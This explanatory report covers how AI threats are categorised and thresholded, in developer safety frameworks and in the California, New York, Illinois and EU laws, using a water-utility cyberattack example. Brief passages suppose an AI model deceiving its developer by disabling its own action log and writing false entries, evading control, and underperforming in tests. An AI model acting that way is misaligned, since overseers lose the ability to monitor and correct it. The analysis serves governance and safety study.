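# Classifying and Assessing AI Threats Under Uncertainty

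## What threat models, categories and thresholds are, and how a definition can fail

AI threat classification means sorting the ways AI systems could cause serious harm into named classes, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and attaching tests, safeguards or legal duties to each. AI companies do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies listing the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Legislators do it in statutes such as SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models. The practice is young. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and companies have since published thresholds of their own (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Companies use similar classes, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)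 lists help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself as common ones.

The most serious events on these lists have never happened, which makes them hard to assess. An insurer can check a model of flood losses against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can yet check an account of an AI-caused catastrophe in this way, and that waiting for the data would defeat the purpose. People therefore have to write the definitions and act on them while there is still little evidence.

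### From a threat model to a duty

A threat model describes how a harm could come about, specifying who or what acts, with which capability, by which steps and to which outcome. For example, four people with ordinary computer skills and no experience of industrial equipment might use a capable AI model to try to cut off a city's water. The actor is the group. The capability is the model's skill at finding weaknesses in networks and writing software to exploit them. The steps are to enter the utility's office network, find a connection from there to the computers that run the pumps and the treatment plant, get past the login and send harmful commands. The outcome is a city without safe water for a week, and some deaths.

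The group is invented, but something similar has happened. Between December 2025 and February 2026, unidentified attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. They got deep into the office network, but their attempt to breach the operational systems failed.

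Specialists divide such accounts into different parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses actor, target and vector (the route of attack). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses hazard, event and consequence, and avoids the phrase "threat modeling" because it implies that someone is making a threat, which is not true of some AI risks. The actor in the water example is human, but the same pumps could stop because an AI system acted on its own, and a category that covers only human attackers would leave that case out.

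A threat category is a named class of threats to which duties or tests attach. OpenAI tracks three in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The attack on the utility falls under cybersecurity. A threshold is the point within a category at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. OpenAI sets two, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must then protect the model with stricter security and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it can, for instance, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release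 the model.

So if tests showed that the group's model could run the whole attack against a reasonably defended utility, the model would be High and OpenAI would have to apply the safeguards. OpenAI has also used the higher threshold, designating a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. The framework's exact wording may change, since OpenAI was already rewriting it in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

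The threat model includes a group, a utility and a city, whereas the threshold describes only the AI model. OpenAI chose this threshold because a company can measure what its model does but not who will try to misuse it. The threshold is therefore a proxy for the danger, and much of the later argument is about how good a proxy it is.

### What people use categories for

Developers and governments put the same categories to at least four uses.

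Categories direct research. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, testers can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, it would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that don't meet all five, such as helping with nuclear weapons or deliberately underperforming in tests, go on a second list for further study. A loose definition does no damage on that list because it only leads to more research.

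Categories also trigger safeguards, and loose definitions are a defect for this purpose because an engineer has to know before release whether the model has crossed the threshold. Categories also determine what a developer must report to the authorities, which requires describing events rather than capabilities. Finally, they let outsiders compare one company's results with another's, but only if the companies define them the same way, which they currently do not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' biological thresholds. OpenAI measures how much its model helps novices relative to the tools of 2021, Anthropic separates novel weapons from known ones, and Google DeepMind publishes no equivalent for its top threshold.

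A definition that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another. "Any attempt to use AI against a water utility" is a good category for researchers, who can learn a lot from a failed attack like the one near Monterrey. As a reporting duty, it would overwhelm the regulator with reports of every clumsy phishing email that a chatbot helped to write. "An attack that kills more than 50 people" gives a regulator a clear threshold, but it doesn't help a security team that has to decide on the first night how seriously to take an intrusion.

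OpenAI has dealt with this by keeping separate definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, describes an internal incident plan whose definitions suit quick operational decisions. Staff then check separately whether the law requires a report. This duplicates some work, but no single definition has to serve both purposes. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* makes the point more broadly, using the term "AI" itself. People define AI in order to build, study or regulate it, so the review does not pick one definition as correct.

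### Vague, ambiguous, and clear but too narrow

Definitions fail in three ways that people often lump together as "unclear".

A term is vague if it has borderline cases that its definition does not settle. For example, a rule might require a developer to add safeguards to any model that can "substantially help" a small group attack a water utility. People who understand the rule and know exactly what the model did could still disagree about whether saving the group three days of reading counts as substantial help. OpenAI's "reasonably hardened" is vague in this way. So is "meaningful uplift", where uplift means the increase in someone's ability to cause harm that is due to an AI system. Jackson and colleagues think this phrase identifies the right concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Developers have trouble with their own wording too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* records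 that Anthropic has conceded "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower biological threshold.

Wording is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. For example, "Developers must report any attack that a model plans or carries out without human direction" may or may not cover an attack that the model planned at a human's request. Each reading can be precise, so two people can each be certain of what a rule requires and still act differently. The cybersecurity row of OpenAI's framework has this problem. Its duties at the High level include safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, for large-scale use inside the company. But the description of the risk beside these duties introduces misalignment "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.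 The safeguards could therefore be required for every High model, or only for those that also have long-range autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, listed the duty with the word "probably".

A coverage gap occurs when a definition, however clear, fails to include an event of the kind it was meant to cover. Suppose the law defines a water attack as one that takes control of pumps or treatment equipment. Attackers instead lock a water utility's staff out of their office computers, and the managers shut the plant because they can no longer run it safely. The water supply stops, but under the law's definition no water attack has taken place. LawAI gives the historical example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through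 space without technically putting them into orbit.

It matters which way a definition fails, because the fixes differ and can work against each other. The obvious fix for vagueness is a number or a checklist. A drafter might replace "reasonably hardened" with "has two-step login and a separate network for the pumps". Anyone can apply that rule, but it excludes a small-town utility that lacks the separate network, even though its customers still depend on it for water. Numbers also go out of date. In the 1990s, according to LawAI, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. That threshold was precise, but ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to revise it six times within a decade.

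Closing a gap in a definition tends to make it vague again. Drafters usually add a catch-all such as "or any attack of comparable seriousness", and people will argue about what counts as "comparable". The alternative is to add clauses and exceptions one at a time, but each one may make a sentence ambiguous. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria LawAI adopts, says a legal definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Precision and flexibility conflict, and even skilled drafting can't fully resolve that. Ambiguity is easier to fix than vagueness or a gap because the drafter can usually just choose one reading, although choosing the narrower one may open a gap.

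### Facts, causes and values

Even a flawless definition leaves people uncertain about what falls under it. Some of that uncertainty is factual (can the model do it?), some is causal (would that lead to harm?) and some is about values (how much harm counts?). Testing the model can settle only the factual question.

Testing is slow and imperfect even there. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. In 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time, while the strongest American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded 5.2% of the time. Frenos did not name the models. Its technology chief said that the software guiding them was fairly simple and that a better setup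 might have raised the scores. A low score therefore shows only what testers got a model to do on one occasion, and OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reviews growing experimental evidence that some models can tell a test from real use. More and better testing is still the right way to address this kind of doubt.

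Further testing of a model's capabilities does not resolve doubts about whether those capabilities would lead to harm. A grader may mark a model's attack plan as successful, but that does not show that the plan would stop a pump at a real water utility. Near Monterrey, the models found a route towards the operational systems, but investigators found no evidence that the attackers had compromised them. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the models invented no new techniques against industrial equipment and mainly sped up the use of known ones. Two readers could accept every test result about the models and still disagree about whether this case proves that the defences hold or was a near miss by attackers with no apparent experience of such targets.

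The formula in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) shows why. It defines risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Testing a model informs one part of the threat, the capability of whoever uses the model. Vulnerability and consequence depend on facts such as whether the utility keeps its pumps on a separate network and whether its staff can run the plant by hand, and finding these out requires studying utilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) accordingly argues that the same capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. Meta, one of the developers, acknowledges that the path to catastrophe is "often extremely complex", with many elements outside the model, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

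Definitions also differ in how much harm they require. Suppose the attack on the utility poisons the supply and kills 200 people, with few other injuries and modest economic damage. OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so the attack is well above that threshold. But its Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the same attack falls far short. OpenAI uses the two thresholds for different purposes and gives its reasons. No experiment could show that either number is mistaken. People have to choose the number, and they can reasonably be asked to defend their choice.

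In practice, the three kinds of doubt are hard to separate. Someone who complains that a cybersecurity threshold is too low may think that the model is weaker than the tests suggest, that utilities are tougher than the threat model assumes, or that a useful product is worth a week without water. The doubts are hardest to separate for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this risk lacks detailed threat models and that it is hard to say how likely such an outcome must be before safeguards become compulsory. Even with agreed thresholds, it adds, capabilities may combine in poorly understood ways, so assessors could not easily tell when a model had crossed one. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking of any claimed risk what evidence would support or undermine it, and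 whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. No evidence will settle a doubt about values, so it helps to identify such doubts before commissioning more tests.

### Where the views part

People disagree about how to draw the categories and how to assess a threat within a category when the evidence is thin or disputed. Some want legislators to fix the categories in statute, others want developers to write them and revise them as they learn, and others would replace the single threshold with a graded scale. To assess a threat, some build numerical estimates step by step along the causal path, while others borrow from intelligence analysts, who use standard words for how likely an event is and state separately how good their evidence is. The two choices are largely independent. For example, a legislator can want the statute to set a fixed number of deaths as the threshold and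 still distrust any assessor's estimate of the probability of reaching it.

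## The case for fixed definitions written into law

People who want legislators to fix the categories argue that those who must obey a rule should be able to find out in advance what it requires. A developer about to spend more than $100 million on training a model needs to know whether the law will cover it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, when this is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, others unintentionally do less and face penalties, and litigation increases while the public is less protected.

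A court must also be able to apply the definition, which is difficult if its terms mean whatever a company's engineers took them to mean. A company should not decide for itself what counts as dangerous, because it earns money by releasing models and can move the threshold when one gets close. California's legislators made a milder version of this complaint when they passed SB 53. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

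Statutes are also hard to undo. The LawAI paper notes that agencies can write and update regulations more easily than legislators can amend laws, but that statutes have more democratic legitimacy and better withstand court challenges.

### Rules, standards and fair notice

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves a judge or jury to decide afterwards whether someone met it. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court set a rule for railway crossings: a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was coming had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later it heard the case of a driver for whom getting out would have been useless, because a train could have arrived by the time he was back in his vehicle. The court largely gave up the rule and let juries decide whether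 a driver had acted reasonably.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was stricter than the later SB 53 and relied on a standard. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers could have learned for certain what "unreasonable risk" meant only from a court, perhaps after the harm had occurred.

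The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. By that reasoning, a rule should determine which models a law covers, because that question comes up with every large training run. A standard is better suited to AI catastrophes, which would be rare and unlike one another. SB 53 roughly follows this division, although it also uses numbers to define a catastrophe.

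American constitutional law limits how vague either kind of provision can be. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts strike down a law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids or that lets officials enforce it as they please. In a leading case from 1926, Oklahoma threatened state contractors with fines and prison if they paid less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Supreme Court ruled against the state because contractors could not tell which of several rates was current or where the locality ended.

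The doctrine supports the argument for clear definitions, but courts probably would not strike down the AI laws under it. Judges apply it less strictly to civil penalties than to criminal ones, and less strictly to economic regulation because businesses can take legal advice. New York's equivalent of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A judge probably would not void such a law over the word "material", which American securities law has used for decades.

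### What SB 53 fixes

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train. Later rounds of training count towards the total. This threshold is a clear rule because an engineer can calculate whether a model exceeds it.

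A developer's duties depend partly on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train the most capable model and have only the basic duties.

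The definition of "catastrophic risk" has more parts. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model, or its release of one, will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

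- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

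A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Any of the following counts:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
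- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Suppose a model that writes code inside the company deceives the developer and defeats the monitoring by switching off the log of its own actions and substituting false entries. The developer must report this only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a safety researcher and a product manager could honestly disagree about whether it does. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the event could still count.

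The provision on catastrophic risk can be read in two ways. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in a way that could have killed hundreds of people but kills three. On one reading, the risk has materialised and the three deaths are the harm. On the other, the risk materialises only when the casualties pass 50. The incident would probably be reportable anyway as a loss of control, but a similar near miss with a biological weapon might not be.

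### How much judgement the numbers leave

Legislators changed many of these terms in the few months between the July 2025 version of the bill, which the Assembly committee's analysis describes, and the enacted law.

| Element | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Extent of the event | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |
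| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always an incident | An incident only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or financial damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

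Legislators simply chose the casualty figure, but a court can still apply it. Halving it widened the definition, but the other changes in the table narrowed the law. Under the enacted text, if a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. This is a gap in the law's coverage, since the wording itself is clear.

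That gap conflicts with one of the law's main purposes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. A regulator learns most from thefts and near misses, many of which developers need not report. The report also says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

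The definition of catastrophic risk also gives a number for the harm but only adjectives for the probability. Suppose a developer's experts agree that a new model has a one-in-5,000 chance each year of helping someone to kill 1,000 people. The harm is far above the threshold, but the law does not specify whether a one-in-5,000 risk is "material". "Foreseeable" leaves open who should have foreseen the harm and how specifically. Applying "materially contribute" requires judging what would have happened without the model. These terms are standards rather than rules, and the numbers beside them can make the definition look more settled than it is.

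Supporters can reply that courts routinely decide what is "foreseeable" and "material" in other fields. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the catastrophic-risk standard gives regulators and courts a concrete duty of care to apply, where before there was only abstract debate. That seems to overstate the law's effect. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then to comply with the framework it has published. It does not specify how capable a model may be or which safeguards are good enough, so the company still assesses much of its own work, although it must now do so in public. A court could therefore find that a company had broken its own framework more easily than it could find that the framework was too weak.

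John Bailey defends this choice in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied California's central definitions almost word for word. New York's legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act that identified large developers by computing power, then amended it to use revenue instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same three routes to catastrophe and the same four kinds of incident as California's law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027,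 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and most of the Illinois duties begin a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, applies its heaviest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". This is, roughly, a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition includes no casualty figure, but a single death can be a "serious incident" under the Act. So can serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Each counts whether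 the AI system led to it directly or indirectly.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, makes "systemic risk" more concrete. It names four risks that developers must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The American definitions have no equivalent of harmful manipulation, so a model that persuaded thousands of people not to get a vaccine would fall outside all three state laws unless it also did something on their lists.

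| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25 creates a presumption |
| Revenue line for the fullest duties | $500 million | Same | Same | None |
| Casualty figure for the central risk | More than 50 | Same | Same | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
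| Who can update the definitions | Legislature, after yearly advice on coverage terms | Legislature, after yearly advice on the whole law | Same as New York | European Commission, for the compute line |

The state laws also differ on when the reporting period begins. In California it begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether an event qualifies may say it has not yet discovered one. In New York and Illinois it begins once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a court can later ask what a sensible company would have concluded. On this point, a standard may make the reporting duty harder to avoid than a fixed rule would.

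Illinois has also gone furthest in requiring outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that this would require private auditors to reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has some force because the law leaves the content of the frameworks so open. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but will find it harder to judge whether it "managed" a risk.

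### A borderline case

One of the four people who want to cut off a city's water gives a frontier model the name of the utility and checks on the model twice a day. The model gets into the network, finds the computers that run the treatment plant and shuts the plant down. Twelve people die and 45 become seriously ill before the supply is safe again. The damage comes to $40 million.

The damage is far below $1 billion, so only the casualties could meet the threshold. The dead and the ill total 57, which is enough, but neither group is large enough alone. The phrase "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" most naturally covers the two groups together, though the developer's lawyers could argue otherwise. They could also question whether an illness from dirty water is an "injury", a word that SB 53's list of definitions does not include. If the group had attacked three towns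 a week apart, with 19 casualties in each, the "single incident" requirement would probably exclude the case, although the July wording, "scheme, or course of conduct", would have covered it.

Next, the model must have done one of the three listed things. It did not help to make a weapon. It did carry out a cyberattack, but a person chose the target and checked on it twice a day. Whether the attack falls within the definition depends on whether this counts as "meaningful" supervision. If it does, the attack would fall outside the definition even if 5,000 people had died. The text also does not specify whose oversight matters. A lawyer for the state might argue that the law means oversight by someone trying to prevent harm, which an attacker does not provide.

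The state's remaining option is to argue that the model evaded its developer's control, since the developer had forbidden such attacks. This reading seems strained because the model did what its user wanted, and the group, if anyone, got around the developer's safeguards.

The model's contribution is easier to establish. The four had no experience of industrial equipment and could hardly have shut down the plant without the model. If they had been experts and the model had saved them a week's work, "materially contribute" would be open to argument too. Foreseeability should not be a serious obstacle after the attack near Monterrey. According to WTOP News, the House sponsor of the Illinois bill cited an attack on a "municipal water and drainage utility", apparently the same one, as evidence that the dangers were real. Yet his bill's definition has the most trouble covering attacks that people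 direct.

So the figure of 50 matters less than the word "meaningful". If the twice-daily checks count as meaningful supervision, the developer probably has no critical safety incident to report in any of the three states. Under the EU's definition, one of the 12 deaths would be enough to make the incident reportable.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Critics of the compute threshold point out that it measures danger indirectly, using computing power as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. The LawAI paper warns that definitions built this way can easily stop serving their purpose. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. More models will also exceed it. Only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030,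 according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition imposes needless rules on fairly harmless models. A fixed threshold could eventually do this while also missing dangerous models.

Drafters have tried to fix this, but each attempt has had a drawback. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model reasonably expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. That would have included efficient models, but developers would have had to predict performance before training. The final version replaced this test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. In the EU, the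 European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it is capable enough. This allows the Commission to regulate smaller dangerous models, but developers can no longer be sure that a model below the threshold is exempt.

The main reply is that a company can estimate computing power before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. Outsiders can also verify computing power, and it is hard to manipulate. In the state laws, the threshold only determines who must publish and report. Covering a harmless model is therefore a tolerable mistake, because its developer just has some extra paperwork to do.

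This reply is much less convincing for dangerous models that the line leaves out. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, set a line a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 53 has no such line, and it covers only models designed for general use. The developer of a small, specialised model that is very good at designing viruses would have no obligations under it.

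Supporters also point out that the law includes a process for updating its definitions. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, taking into account whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. But the department can only advise, and legislators must amend the statute to change a definition. The July bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The law also requires the yearly review only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and not for "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the definitions that caused nearly all the trouble in the water case.

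### Whether the states will stay aligned

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues for a single federal law that overrides state ones, because experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. So far, the definitions in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to give this concern little support. A developer that has determined whether an event is a critical safety incident in California has mostly done so for the other two states, and can prepare for the shorter reporting deadline in all three. WTOP News reported that lawmakers estimate the three states represent about 40% of the American AI market, so their shared text already works almost as a national standard. A bipartisan draft in Congress would make a similar approach federal and override certain state laws for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress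 And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

However, states that copied the definitions also copied their gaps, and nothing requires the states to keep their definitions the same. If California's legislators change the compute threshold in response to the state's first review, New York and Illinois will keep the old one until their own legislators act.

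## The case for categories that developers define and revise

A company can change a definition in its own safety framework as soon as its leaders agree, without waiting for three state legislatures to amend their laws. People who would leave the categories to developers think this speed matters because AI models change much faster than statutes.

Developers also see the evidence first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests it had run over the previous few days. It ran more tests and designated the model Critical on 1 September. No legislature could have written and passed a definition in those 25 days, and no legislator would have known that one was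 needed unless the company had told them.

A developer can also test for a capability before anyone has used it to cause harm. Most of SB 53's incident reports are due only after harm has occurred, but a capability threshold requires only a test result. The developer can therefore add safeguards before the four people in the water example find a model to help them.

Finally, mistakes are easier to fix. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document", and in 2025 it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because its staff had not used them in their work. Legislators might have left two useless levels in a statute for years. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary fairly critical of the new text, still described it as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also described the treatment of misalignment inside the company as much better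 than the old version's single sentence on alignment.

### From a broad domain to a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how developers turn a general worry into something they can test. The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Analysts begin with a broad domain where a catastrophe is conceivable, such as cyberattacks. They narrow it to a specific outcome that AI could help particular people bring about, then work out which tasks those people would need help with. The threshold describes the capability that would provide that help. In the water example, analysts would narrow cyberattacks to beginners cutting off a city's water, and might arrive at a threshold much like OpenAI's High level. Analysts can also start from what a model can do and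 ask who might misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches.

The Forum's "enabling capability threshold" is the point at which a model could cause extreme harm if the company released it without extra safeguards. Once a model crosses that threshold, the company needs a separate one for deciding whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The company can rely mostly on testing to judge whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. The decision about safeguards also depends on how well they will hold up and how well society could cope if they failed, which are much harder to test.

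Frameworks leave out most risks. The Forum thinks they are best suited to risks that go beyond what existing tools allow, could cause severe, large-scale harm, have a credible path to that harm, and could cause it suddenly or irreversibly. A risk can be credible, it adds, even if it is unlikely. All of the Forum's members cover at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. They agree less about the scale of harm. The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale damage, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions.

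### What OpenAI asks of a category

OpenAI's five criteria for fully tracking a capability resemble the Forum's features, with measurability added. They are not equally demanding.

"Plausible" is the easiest criterion to meet. According to OpenAI, it "must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". There must be a route to the harm, but there is no minimum likelihood that anyone will complete it. The attack on the water utility passes because a specialist can list every step. An attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success would also pass if someone could describe how it would work.

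A whole category counts as "severe" if just one plausible threat model in it reaches OpenAI's figures for severe harm. An attack on hundreds of water utilities at once might reach them, but an attack on one town's supply would not. "Net new" is broad, because the outcome need only be new "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Shutting down a water plant would be net new for the four beginners, who could not have done it in 2021, even though a government's hackers could have. A slow harm can still count as "instantaneous or irremediable" if nobody could feasibly prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

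OpenAI's "measurable" requirement does the most to keep capabilities off its list of tracked categories. The company must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Few harms are more severe than a nuclear explosion, yet the company tracks this risk less closely than it tracks cyberattacks. That is defensible because a threshold that nobody can test would have no effect, but it means the list of tracked categories partly reflects what testers know how to measure.

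OpenAI also split its old "model autonomy" category. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself, to the research list because the threat models for them were not mature enough.

For the capabilities it does track, OpenAI defines "High" as a significant increase in an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" as a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The company first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper testing, for example by outside experts or in a laboratory. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The group considers all the evidence and does not have to follow the scores, so whether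 a model has reached a threshold is a judgement made by people who work for the company.

### Three biological thresholds

OpenAI's biological thresholds leave much to that judgement. A model reaches the High threshold if it can help novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human help.

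Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model meets the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use non-novel chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause much more harm than past catastrophes, and concerns help for more capable groups. A model that guides a biology graduate through making a known pathogen could fall under CB-1, while one that helps a team of specialists design a pathogen unlike any in nature could fall under CB-2.

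Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the company mostly used one level for each risk, while OpenAI and Anthropic used several. Google DeepMind says these levels correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the evaluation found that the company did not define those terms.

The italics in the table mark the words that carry the judgement.

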